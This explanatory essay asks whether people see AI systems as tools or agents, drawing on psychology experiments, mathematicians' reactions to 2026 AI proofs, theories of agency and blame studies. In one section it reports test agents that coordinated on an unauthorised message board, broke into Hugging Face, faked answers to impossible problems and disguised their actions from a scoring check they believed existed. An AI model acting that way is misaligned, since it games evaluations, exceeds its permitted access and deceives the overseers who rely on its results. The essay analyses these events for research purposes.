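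They listed 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having desires, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but only slightly more so on the shared ones.

About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Santoro and Monin found the same in four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in total, including one in which they only told people that AI was improving.

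They had also expected people to downgrade the shared attributes, as Tesler's remark would suggest, but this didn't happen. People who read about AI considered logic as essential to being human as the others did. The higher ratings for the distinctive attributes could favour the tool view, because one of these attributes is having desires, which AI lacks on that view. Someone who considers desires more essential to being human after reading about AI has a reason to call even a brilliant reasoner a tool. This is only a possibility, since participants rated what matters in humans and not how much mind AI has. They also read about AI progress in general and didn't judge any of AI's work.

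*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did find a downgrade. It reports three experiments with 920 people in China. In the first, some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, some read that robots such as the Roomba had very little, and some read nothing. All then rated seven abilities, including planning, thought and communication, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The last two effect sizes in the table were calculated from the reported means and standard deviations.

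| Experiment | Participants | Groups compared | Importance of agency | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 in three groups | High or low robot agency | 4.65 and 5.20 | 0.59 |
| 1 | As above | High robot agency or no text | 4.65 and 5.01 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 350 | High or low robot agency | 4.85 and 5.27 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 330 | High or low threat to human distinctiveness | 4.63 and 4.84 | 0.23 |

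The scale makes these differences hard to interpret. A lower score could mean that people valued planning less in humans, or that they now thought robots needed it more, which is close to what they had read about ChatGPT. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans, which may be why they found no downgrade. Xu and colleagues suggest a different reason, that earlier studies asked about abilities such as computation, which people have long attributed to machines.

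Xu and colleagues think people downgrade agency because advanced robots threaten the sense that humans are distinctive. In the second experiment, those who read about highly agentic robots agreed more that the line between humans and machines was blurring (5.10 against 4.09 out of 7). But the researchers estimate that this threat accounted for only 0.08 of the 0.42-point drop, about a fifth.

The third experiment varied the threat directly. One text argued that robots' behaviour is enough to show humanlike agency. The other argued that it isn't, because the mechanisms behind it are fundamentally different from ours. People who read the second text felt less threatened and rated agency as more important to humans. That text is close to an argument for the tool view. So people may keep seeing humans as special either by denying that machines really plan or by deciding that planning matters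 less. If so, the downgrade of agency that Xu and colleagues found is an alternative to the tool view and doesn't lead to it. In their first two experiments, people who read about advanced systems in fact saw more agency in robots than people who read about simple ones.

People don't always respond to more capable machines by distinguishing them more sharply from humans. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that people saw a more humanlike mind in AI with social and emotional skills, and then saw less humanness in human employees.

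Only one of these lines of research varied output quality. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny ran 11 experiments with 6,801 participants, who saw jokes, stories, poems or pictures credited to either AI or a human. Participants felt more confident in their own creative ability when they thought AI had made the work, whether the work was good or bad. The effect weakened for tasks based on facts. Reich and Teeny conclude that people believe AI in general is worse than humans at creative work, and that this belief affects how they compare themselves with AI more than the piece in front of them does. The experiments measured self-confidence, not perceived agency, but a belief that persists even when people see good AI work could also keep them seeing AI as a mere tool.

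### Why people might drop a test

People may have good reason to stop treating an achievement as a sign of mind if they have learned how the machine did it and realised that the test was a bad one. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov: "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He objected that its victory revealed nothing about how people play.

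An example with invented numbers shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a chess program really plans. They expect it to beat the champion 90% of the time if it plans and 10% of the time if it doesn't. After it wins, they should raise the 20% to about 69%. They then learn that a program can win by checking enormous numbers of positions, and now think that one without real planning would win 60% of the time. With that figure, the win should raise the 20% to only about 27%.

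A person can go from 69% to 27% without being prejudiced against machines. But the win is still some evidence of planning, because a program that plans remains more likely to win than one that doesn't, so going all the way back to 20% would be an overreaction.

People who want to protect human distinctiveness start from the belief that humans must have something machines lack, and drop any test that a machine passes. One sign of this is that they hold machines to a standard they don't apply to humans. Monin told Simmons that people respond to each advance by complaining that AI is only doing "mimicry and pattern matching", although humans also learn by imitation.

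People who use a system every day stop wondering about it, without needing an argument. Santoro and Monin, whose data predate ChatGPT, ask whether people will get so used to AI advances that they no longer feel a need to rethink what makes humans special. If so, familiarity could strengthen the view of AI as a tool while weakening the effect Santoro and Monin found.

Researchers could separate these reasons by changing one condition at a time and measuring how much agency people see in the same system:

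| Reason for dropping the test | Learning how the system works | Reassurance that humans are special in other ways | Months of routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test was bad | Agency falls if the method needs no planning | No change | Little change |
| Human distinctiveness | Little change | Agency recovers | Little change |
| Familiarity | Little change | No change | Agency falls |

Someone protecting human distinctiveness might use the method as an excuse to discount a machine's achievement, so the researchers should also attribute the same method to a human and see whether people discount that person's achievement as much. It would help to have people write down beforehand what would convince them that a machine has agency. The mathematician Aaron Pixton does something close to this in *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2026), the August counterpart to an assessment he wrote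 a year earlier, though he records how useful the models are to him, not how much agency they seem to have.

### Mathematicians and the proofs of 2026

Mathematicians have had their standards for agency tested more suddenly than most groups. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, and in October it released 722 manuscripts. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The reactions below come from people who chose to publish their views, many of whom have careers at stake, so they illustrate possible reasons but don't show how common each one is.

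Timothy Gowers of Cambridge is the clearest example of someone revising a test. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), he recalls that people could at first laugh off AI "solutions" because many were answers a model had found in the existing literature. Then a model produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical help from him, and he raised his opinion of it considerably. He would have had little reason to do that if he only wanted to protect human distinctiveness.

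In August, Gowers (2026) called OpenAI's ten results "extraordinarily impressive" in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, he also observed that experts are amazed at first, then look closely and find that the approach wasn't especially novel. He thought an expert human could have found it with a small hint. He may be right, but the same is true of many theorems that made mathematicians' careers.

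Gowers thinks the models lack a "nose", a sense of when an approach is worth pursuing. This sense is close to the planning and self-control included in measures of agency. He said in advance that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem in combinatorics would change his mind. He also admits that he may be clinging to the hope that humans will keep contributing for a while.

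In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Qi Guo of Renmin University starts from the principle that "AI is a tool" and proposes judging a paper's human contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Under this rule, the standard rises as the tools improve, so the same paper earns its human author less credit each time. The AI doesn't gain that credit either. Guo's evidence for the tool view includes the gap between AI scores on two versions of a test. Leading systems scored 90–93% on one, against a human average of about 66%, but similar systems scored only 8–30 on an interactive version where the human baseline is 100.

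The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede are harder to classify. After the Riemann announcement, they argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people value proofs because they can understand and share them. This standard is old, though the timing looks convenient. Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with the late mathematician William Thurston's statement that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026) wants to redefine "mathematician" along the lines of an essay Thurston wrote more than 30 years ago. The complaint also has some basis in the quality of the output. Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that Alpöge withheld a 250,000-page written draft that he considered "slop".

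How critics respond to explanations of the proof may show whether understanding was their real concern. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists attempts to explain it, many by people working with AI. One group at Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean code to about 300,000 lines, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State produced a readable 73-page account that Claude drafted. If critics come to understand the proof from such texts and accept it as a triumph, they were applying their stated standard. If they understand it but then ask for something else that only humans do, they were more likely protecting human distinctiveness.

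*Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) quotes a message in which Josephine Yu marvels at the human brains behind beautiful ideas and says that AI-generated mathematics doesn't bring "the same level of awe or joy". Yu openly values the human origin of the work, but doesn't deny that machines can do mathematics. Yu's judgement is about what is worth admiring, and someone could share it while thinking that the system has a great deal of agency.

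Work can also lose value because there is more of it. McBurnett quotes Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, who compare theorems to gold in a city where strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone. Once gold is plentiful, it can't serve as money. They want mathematicians to prize "intellectual agency" instead, which for them includes judgement, vision and deep understanding. Their idea of agency leaves out proving theorems, just as machines have become good at it. Fear for jobs may also play a part. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford admits to this fear and says that colleagues often confuse it with the question of what mathematics is for.

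Familiarity is the hardest reason to find here. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes grief and anger, which aren't signs of boredom. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, had called OpenAI's October release arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics, and only six weeks later considered giving that title to the Riemann proof. Matt Baker comes closer to familiarity when he describes his own habits and lists proving new theorems alongside proofreading exams among the uses of a "fantastic tool". But repeated use also teaches people about a system's limits. Gowers writes that a model often claims to have reduced a problem to a narrower one, and that this sounds promising at first but not after it has happened five times.

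### Seeing more than a tool

Other people raised their opinion of the systems as the results improved. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocked the sceptics in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive term for language models from 2021. Some readers missed the irony and scolded him for insulting systems that had just proved the hypothesis. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental work.

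Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that people had named proving the hypothesis more often than any other challenge as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A machine's passing that test is not a good enough reason for anyone who accepted it before November to drop it.

The mathematician Daniel Litt wrote in July 2025 that an AI proof of the hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, and listed long-term planning among the likely obstacles. By early 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he thought it very likely that the technology was "bigger than the computer". He had changed his mind a great deal, but he was still comparing the technology to a tool.

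Most of these statements are about ability, and they leave open whether a system has goals of its own. Even Noam Brown, who works for OpenAI, responded to an earlier run of results by listing what its models still couldn't do. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes him saying the company's model wasn't "building new branches of mathematics". Baker makes stronger claims about ability than most, but still calls AI a tool. He thinks the evidence points "decisively away" from anything special about human creativity, and expects AI soon to be at least as creative as the most creative mathematicians alive.

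## When calling the system a tool is a mistake

Baker's two opinions are compatible, because whether AI is a tool depends on whether it has goals of its own, not on how creative it is. When people come to see less agency in a system, they are mistaken only if it has agency that they now overlook. If it has none, their view has become more accurate, even if an excellent picture was a poor reason to change it.

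To judge when calling the system a tool is a mistake, we need to know what agency is, and there is no agreed definition. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that AI researchers often call systems agents without implying subjectivity or moral responsibility, which is in tension with what philosophers mean by the word. Dennett's intentional stance and Leonard Dung's graded account of agency both apply to machines as well as people.

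### Agency as whatever makes prediction work

Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, people reason from what it is made of and the laws of nature, like a cook who knows what happens to a pot on a hot burner. From the design stance, they assume it will work as designed, as most of us do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent. Dennett (1981) explains in *True Believers* that they work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

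Dennett (1981) holds that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really does have beliefs. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) had claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a chess computer helps people predict its moves. He called the choice of stance pragmatic. The computer's opponent can take the intentional stance, its programmer the design stance and its repairer the physical stance without contradicting each other. The tool view can be unhelpful but not false on the 1971 version, but it can be false on the 1981 version, because someone who denies that a system wants anything may be missing an objective pattern in its behaviour.

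One worry is that this counts too many things as agents. Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough, and even that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter "unity condition", which allows talk of goals only when it ties together behaviours that otherwise have little in common. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many things it senses, and a purely physical description wouldn't show what these have in common. A thermostat responds in one way to one kind of input, so a mechanical description leaves nothing out.

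*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number. It measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. Suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses between two doors, one of which has cheese behind it. If *p* is the probability that the best-fitting model of a cheese-seeking mouse gives to each choice it actually makes, the score is the average of

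log₂ *p* − log₂ ½.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1, one that goes there 90% of the time scores about 0.53, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The score doesn't measure how good the result is, so a mouse that always went to the empty door would also score 1 for the goal of reaching that door.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, agrees that usefulness for prediction is enough for a minimal kind of goal, but thinks there is much more to agency. Dung's account has five features:

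- Goal-directedness: the system seeks certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them despite disturbances.
- Autonomy: it can start acting without someone setting it off and, at higher levels, relies on what it has learned.
- Efficacy: it affects the world without needing a person to act on its output.
- Planning: it makes decisions that build on each other over a long period.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, which for Dung involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on its reasons.

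A system must be goal-directed to be an agent, but the other four features can vary independently. None of the five requires consciousness by definition.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) has a similar list that also includes underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. By that measure, a system that produces a proof on request is more agentic than one that needs the prompter to dictate each step.

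Dung rates language models low on autonomy and efficacy, because ChatGPT does nothing until someone prompts it and, without added tools, produces only text. But Dung says large language models do have a goal, which is to predict text accurately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues instead that a model trained only to imitate human text has no goals, and that models usually acquire them in later training, when developers teach them to follow instructions and reward them for answers that people like. The chatbots most people use have had this later training, so the disagreement matters little for them.

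### What good output can show

A simple argument suggests that the quality of a system's work can't tell us whether it is a tool:

1. A tool has no goals beyond its user's.
2. Good output does not show that a system has such goals.
3. So good output alone settles nothing either way.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the second premise covers only one direction. The argument also needs the premise that good output does not show that a system lacks goals of its own. This is easy to defend, since an obedient system and one with other aims could produce the same proof, just as a loyal employee and one about to join a competitor could write the same report. Anyone who concludes from a system's excellent work that it is a mere tool has to reject this premise.

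The first premise needs a clearer meaning of "beyond". A system with a hard task has to pursue smaller goals that its user never mentioned, as a chess program does when it tries to capture a queen. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates agents partly by how complex the goals are that they can "form or pursue", which covers both assigned goals and goals the system came up with. A better test is whether the system would keep pursuing a goal when its user would want it to stop. Even this isn't enough, because a car with a stuck accelerator also keeps going. The system would also have to look for another route when something blocks its way, which the car doesn't do.

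A tool in this sense can still have a good deal of agency. A system might plan brilliantly and have no goals except its user's. If people correctly call it a tool but conclude that it can't plan, they may rate its agency too low, because measures of perceived agency usually include questions about planning.

Planning is also a problem for the second premise. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that solving problems requires a capacity to find and carry out plans and sub-goals, which users often can't specify in advance. If so, the solution to a hard problem is some evidence of planning, though not conclusive evidence. For example, the program AlphaStar follows complex, flexible strategies over long periods in the video game StarCraft, yet *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats it as an open question how far the program represents the long-term consequences of its actions.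 The second premise therefore holds for a system's own goals, but good output can be some evidence of planning.

### When nobody foresaw the result

One reply is that if neither the prompter nor the programmers foresaw a picture, it can't simply carry out their purposes, so the system must have had purposes of its own. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) accept the first claim but not the conclusion. They object to the view that the intentions behind AI's creative work belong to the people who programmed the system, chose its training data or wrote the prompt, because none of these people can accurately envision the output. Some programs also rewrite the prompt before using it, which further reduces the prompter's control.

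Pearson and colleagues think AI can be creative even though it appears incapable of intentional agency, by which they mean acting on goals that one consciously represents and desires. In their view, creativity is an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. Someone who knocks over some paints and happens to make a beautiful picture isn't creative, because they couldn't be expected to do it again. A black box that kept producing masterpieces would be creative, even if it couldn't communicate any intention or understanding. On this account, enough good output shows that a system has creative ability, but not that it intended what it made.

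The objection to crediting people's intentions goes too far, because people can intend a result without foreseeing its details. Someone who asks for a surprising picture of a lighthouse gets what they wanted when the picture surprises them. Their lack of foresight shows only that they didn't choose every detail, not that they had no relevant intention, much less that the system had one.

Pearson and colleagues also count responsiveness to obstacles as a sign of creative ability, which is closer to evidence of goals. In their example, a user interrupts a language model to say that its story isn't creative, and the model changes its approach. But the interruption is effectively a new instruction, and an obedient tool would respond the same way. It would be more revealing to see how the model handles an obstacle when nobody tells it what to do.

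They argue that their account fits how people talk, citing a rise in the phrase "creative AI" in books and news up to 2022. They acknowledge that the phrase can appear in a sentence denying that AI is creative. Its rise may also just reflect people writing more about AI.

A survey suggests that many people connect creativity with agency. In July 2021, 161 people read accounts in which a human, an AI or a human-AI team painted a picture and discovered a vaccine (Moruzzi 2023, *Creative Agents*). Participants who saw more agency in the maker also tended to see more creativity and to accept it more readily as the author. When a human and an AI worked together, most participants called the AI a tool. The survey did not vary the quality of the work. It also did not establish whether people deny that AI is creative because they see no agency in it. Denying it for that reason would be a mistake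 if Pearson and colleagues are right.

### From a calculator to a break-in

The table applies Dung's features to four cases. Dung discusses the calculator's lack of goals, but the other ratings are rough applications of the definitions.

| Feature | Calculator | Picture from one prompt | October 2026 mathematics manuscripts | Agents in the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None | Little sign | Probably, within each problem | Strong |
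| Autonomy | None | Very low | Low, since people set each problem | High once people had started them |
| Efficacy | None | None | Low | High |
| Planning | None | Little sign | Probably substantial | Substantial |
| Acting for reasons | None | No sign | Unclear | Unclear |

A calculator produces nearly perfect output, and calling it a tool is correct. The design stance is enough to predict that it will show 56 when someone enters 7 × 8. As Dung points out, saying that it wants to calculate correctly adds nothing, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state.

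An image generator is much harder to predict in detail. But assuming that it is trying to please the prompter helps predict its output little better than knowing that its makers built it to match pictures to words. If the connection fails halfway through, an ordinary generator doesn't look for another way to finish. The tool view seems correct here too, however beautiful the picture is. A system that inspected its pictures, rejected some and tried new methods would be a less clear case, even if the final picture was the same.

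OpenAI's October manuscripts are harder to classify. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and the 722 manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of them. The prompts were highly underspecified, because a person who knows how to prove a theorem doesn't need the model to find a proof. Nobody can predict such a proof line by line, but assuming that the model is trying to prove the theorem should help predict that it will abandon approaches that lead nowhere. The intentional stance is therefore useful within each problem.

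The manuscripts give much less reason to think that the model wanted anything beyond what the prompt asked for. According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most current systems respond to prompts without keeping stable goals from one interaction to the next. In the case of an earlier OpenAI proof, some of the model's persistence came from the people who wrote the prompt. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Scientific American, said most of that prompt was there to get the model "to actually put in the effort".

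A finished manuscript may also not show how much people guided the work, as in the dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery. For the ten results that preceded the October release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model found the arguments and that humans then used it to prepare the manuscripts. The model's behaviour on the roughly 3,600 problems without published progress could be more informative about its agency, for example whether it admitted failure or tried to pass off a flawed proof as complete. Based on the manuscripts, people can reasonably call the model a tool, but they would probably be wrong to think that it doesn't plan.

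The break-in is different because the agents did things that their developer didn't want. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity problems and meant them to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later.

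Many agents had problems they couldn't solve as intended. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those with harder problems and more room to reason could be more likely to join in.

The intentional stance works well here if the observer identifies the right goal. The agents tried to learn how the scoring worked and to disguise what they had done, as we would expect if they wanted a passing score and believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers. If they had only wanted the answers, they should have stopped once they could produce them, but they could do so within hours and still carried on. METR concluded that learning about the scoring was the main motive for the attack.

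METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents had inferred that it existed, partly from a paper about the test. Dennett thinks that attributing a false belief requires a special story about how it arose, and here the paper is part of that story. Someone who knew only how OpenAI had designed the test would have had no reason to expect the agents to hide anything from a check that didn't exist.

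METR's account of the agents' motives relies on their written reasoning, which may not fully explain their behaviour. There was so much of this reasoning that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. But the actions of the agents it studied also fit the motive METR gives.

Some of what the agents did doesn't fit the simple goal of passing their own tests. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. OpenAI's report suggests this cooperation may have come from the company training its models to work together through an official tool. But one agent judged the attack malicious and decided not to take part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of METR's report.

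The agents' goals also seem not to have been very stable. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into systems during this test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software setup of its public products. A system that behaves so differently under different instructions is more like a tool than one that would attack whatever its instructions, although instructions affect people's behaviour too. A reader of Cotra's essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description and suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. That may be right, but a system that tries many ways to complete a task after its developer would want it to stop isn't a mere tool.

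### What the system does when blocked or left alone

The quality of the work would have been a poor guide to agency in these cases. The October manuscripts are impressive, but they are little evidence of whether the model has goals of its own. The clearest evidence of such goals came from agents that faked answers to impossible problems, though those answers were worthless as solutions.

Better evidence comes from what a system does when something blocks it. A system that repeats the same action may be following a routine, while one that finds several ways to the same result is easier to understand as having a goal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) discusses a related criterion, that an agent would change its behaviour if it knew its actions affected the world differently.

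Researchers can also change whether the result is worth having. Dung mentions "outcome devaluation" experiments on animals. In a typical one, a rat learns to press a lever for food, which the researchers then make unappealing. If the rat stops pressing without further training, it was probably acting for the food and not out of habit. Researchers could similarly tell an AI system halfway through a task that nobody needs the result any more. If it only served the user's purpose, it should stop. If it carried on, they could block its usual method to see whether it was following a routine or would find another way.

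Researchers can also learn from what a system does when people leave it alone. ChatGPT in its basic form waits for the next prompt, while the agents in the break-in organised projects that lasted for days. But researchers would have to vary the instructions in all these tests, since a system may persist only because someone prompted it to.

A visitor to an art fair sees none of this. If an excellent picture makes the visitor see less agency in Midjourney, the new opinion may be more accurate, but the picture doesn't justify it. The picture also doesn't justify concluding that Midjourney has goals of its own.

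### Human action at a distance

Some philosophers would object that even the break-in was something people did, through machines they had built. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa gives the example of software that monitors people's mental health. If the information about a user is ambiguous, the software may decide to overestimate the risk of self-harm. That decision makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. Popa argues that even the goals a system sets for itself are sub-goals of the ones humans gave it.

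Popa thinks AI systems can have a minimal kind of agency, so they aren't simple tools, but this agency depends on human goals and carries no moral responsibility. Popa contrasts this view with that of Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime, who treat AI systems more like other artefacts and place responsibility for them with the developer.

The argument works well for the monitoring software, but it is harder to say which human goal the attack on Hugging Face served. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, and faked results would have defeated that purpose. A defender of Popa's view could point to the training, since OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, as when an agent copied a hidden program it was supposed to recreate. People would then have caused the agents' goals without choosing them. But parents cause many of their children's habits in the same way, and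 we don't usually say that the parents are acting whenever their children do.

Popa could reply that nobody designs a child to serve a research programme. This difference is real and may matter a great deal for responsibility, but it concerns where the goals came from. Dung's account deliberately leaves origins out, so two systems with the same abilities have the same agency regardless of who or what produced them. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the concept of agency is for. The lawsuits that followed the break-in can hold people responsible without settling whether the agents had goals. But someone trying to predict what the agents would do next would have had to consider those goals, because what OpenAI wanted from the test was a poor guide to their behaviour.

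## Who is held responsible when something goes wrong

What people think of an AI system may affect whom they blame when it does harm. Someone who sees it as a mere tool has to place the blame elsewhere, perhaps on the user who gave the instructions, the company that developed or deployed the system, or even the victim.

The experiments on this question varied how much a system decided for itself, how a text described it, or whether people could assign it any fault, but none varied output quality. They bear on the last step of the claim, from perceived agency to responsibility, and can't show whether high-quality output triggers that step.

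### Cause, blame and legal fault

In one case Nguyen and colleagues gave mock jurors, an AI system deleted important business data from a shared server. The victim, who managed the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups.

Causal responsibility means having brought about the harm. An AI system that deletes data is causally responsible for the loss, just as a storm would be if it flooded the server room. Blame is a moral judgement that someone should have acted differently. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes blame as a way to uphold moral standards and control how others behave, so blaming something that can't respond would be pointless.

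Legal fault is narrower than causation or blame. Nguyen and colleagues trained their jurors to judge it by asking whether a party took less care than a reasonable party would have, whether the harm would have happened without that party, and whether the party could have foreseen it. American courts can find fault only in a legal person, such as a human or a company, and an AI system isn't one. People can therefore think an AI system caused harm without blaming it, or blame it even though no court could.

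### Who chose the harmful act

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people divide responsibility between an AI system and its user. About 160 people in the United Kingdom and the United States read that an AI had broken into hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, causing millions of dollars in losses. Shortly before, a user called Henry Brown had been talking to it. Each participant read one of three versions:

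- Low agency: Brown told the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank.
- Medium agency: Brown asked it to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided to hack the bank.
- High agency: Brown only mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign. The AI concluded that money would increase its own influence and decided to hack the bank.

Participants rated the AI and Brown separately, from 0 to 100.

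| AI's agency | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

People blamed Brown more when he had ordered the crime, and the AI more when it had chosen the crime itself. This fits the idea that people who see less agency in a system blame its user instead. But in the low-agency version, Brown also ordered a crime rather than just wanting money, so people would presumably have blamed him more whatever they thought of the AI.

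The medium and high versions are easier to compare, because Brown asked for nothing illegal in either. Giving the AI an aim of its own in the high version made almost no difference to blame. Blame seems to have depended on whether the AI chose the harmful act, not on whether it had goals beyond Brown's. Someone could therefore see the medium-agency AI as a tool, because it was trying to do what Brown asked, and still blame it as much as one that wanted power.

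Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human broke into the accounts. A human who followed an explicit order to hack the bank got a blame rating of 87, compared with 47 for an AI that followed the same order. When the hacker had chosen the crime, the ratings were 94 for a human and 74 for an AI. Following an order therefore reduced blame much more for an AI than for a human, perhaps because people assume that a human can refuse. The act is the same in this comparison, but humans and AI systems differ in more than autonomy, so it can't isolate the effect of perceived agency.

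Another study added the AI's developer to the scenario. In the low-agency version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the medium-agency version, the developer had skipped those tests, and Brown had left the AI unsupervised. Participants thought the developer was as much a cause as Brown, roughly, in the low-agency version, and about as much a cause as the AI in the medium-agency version.

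Adding the developer to the story lowered Brown's ratings, clearly in the medium-agency version and less clearly in the other, even though the new story gave him an extra fault. It hardly changed the AI's ratings. The developer's ratings for cause and blame did not differ significantly between the two versions, so people did not excuse a negligent company when its AI had made the decision. However, both versions described a negligent company, and people might judge a developer quite differently if it had tested its system carefully.

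The number of parties in the story also affected how much people blamed the user. In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the medium-agency version, Brown's blame rating was 28, compared with 50 among other participants who read about a single system. He did the same thing in both stories, and participants could give everyone a high rating. A user may therefore get more blame in a short news report that mentions only "the AI" and its user than in a detailed investigation.

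### When jurors can't blame the machine

In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 199 Americans each judged two of four cases. The cases were the deleted data, a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan and a leaked manuscript. As jurors, they first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.

Among the 190 jurors who passed attention checks on both of their cases, 36% assigned the AI system some fault in at least one. They did so in 40% of verdicts on the manuscript and 37% on the deleted data, but in 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the weight-loss plan. By design, the deployer had contributed to the harm in the first two cases but not in the other two. Jurors therefore blamed the AI more often when they also had reason to blame the deployer, though the cases differed in other ways too.

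Jurors who saw more agency in AI assigned it little or no more fault. The correlation was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.25, which includes zero and makes a strong relationship unlikely. However, the jurors rated the agency of the AI systems they use every day, not the ones in the cases. The two agency questions had an estimated reliability of only 0.60, and such imprecision tends to weaken a correlation, but adjusting for it would raise the correlation only to about 0.15.

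The jurors' comments suggest why the relationship is so weak. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data because it hadn't checked with anyone first, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another described something close to a tool, writing that the AI could delete files only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to", but still gave it 35% of the fault in the same case.

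The researchers then told everyone that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without assigning any to it. Three jurors who had first given identical verdicts on the leaked manuscript each redistributed the AI's 15% differently.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second verdict, juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
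| Second verdict, juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second verdict, juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Juror B divided it among the other three parties in proportion to the fault they already had. Without the AI, the remaining shares add up to 85, so the victim's becomes 10 ÷ 85, or about 12%, and the other two grow by the same factor. Juror C moved the AI's 15 points, plus another 10 from the deployer, to the victim and the user.

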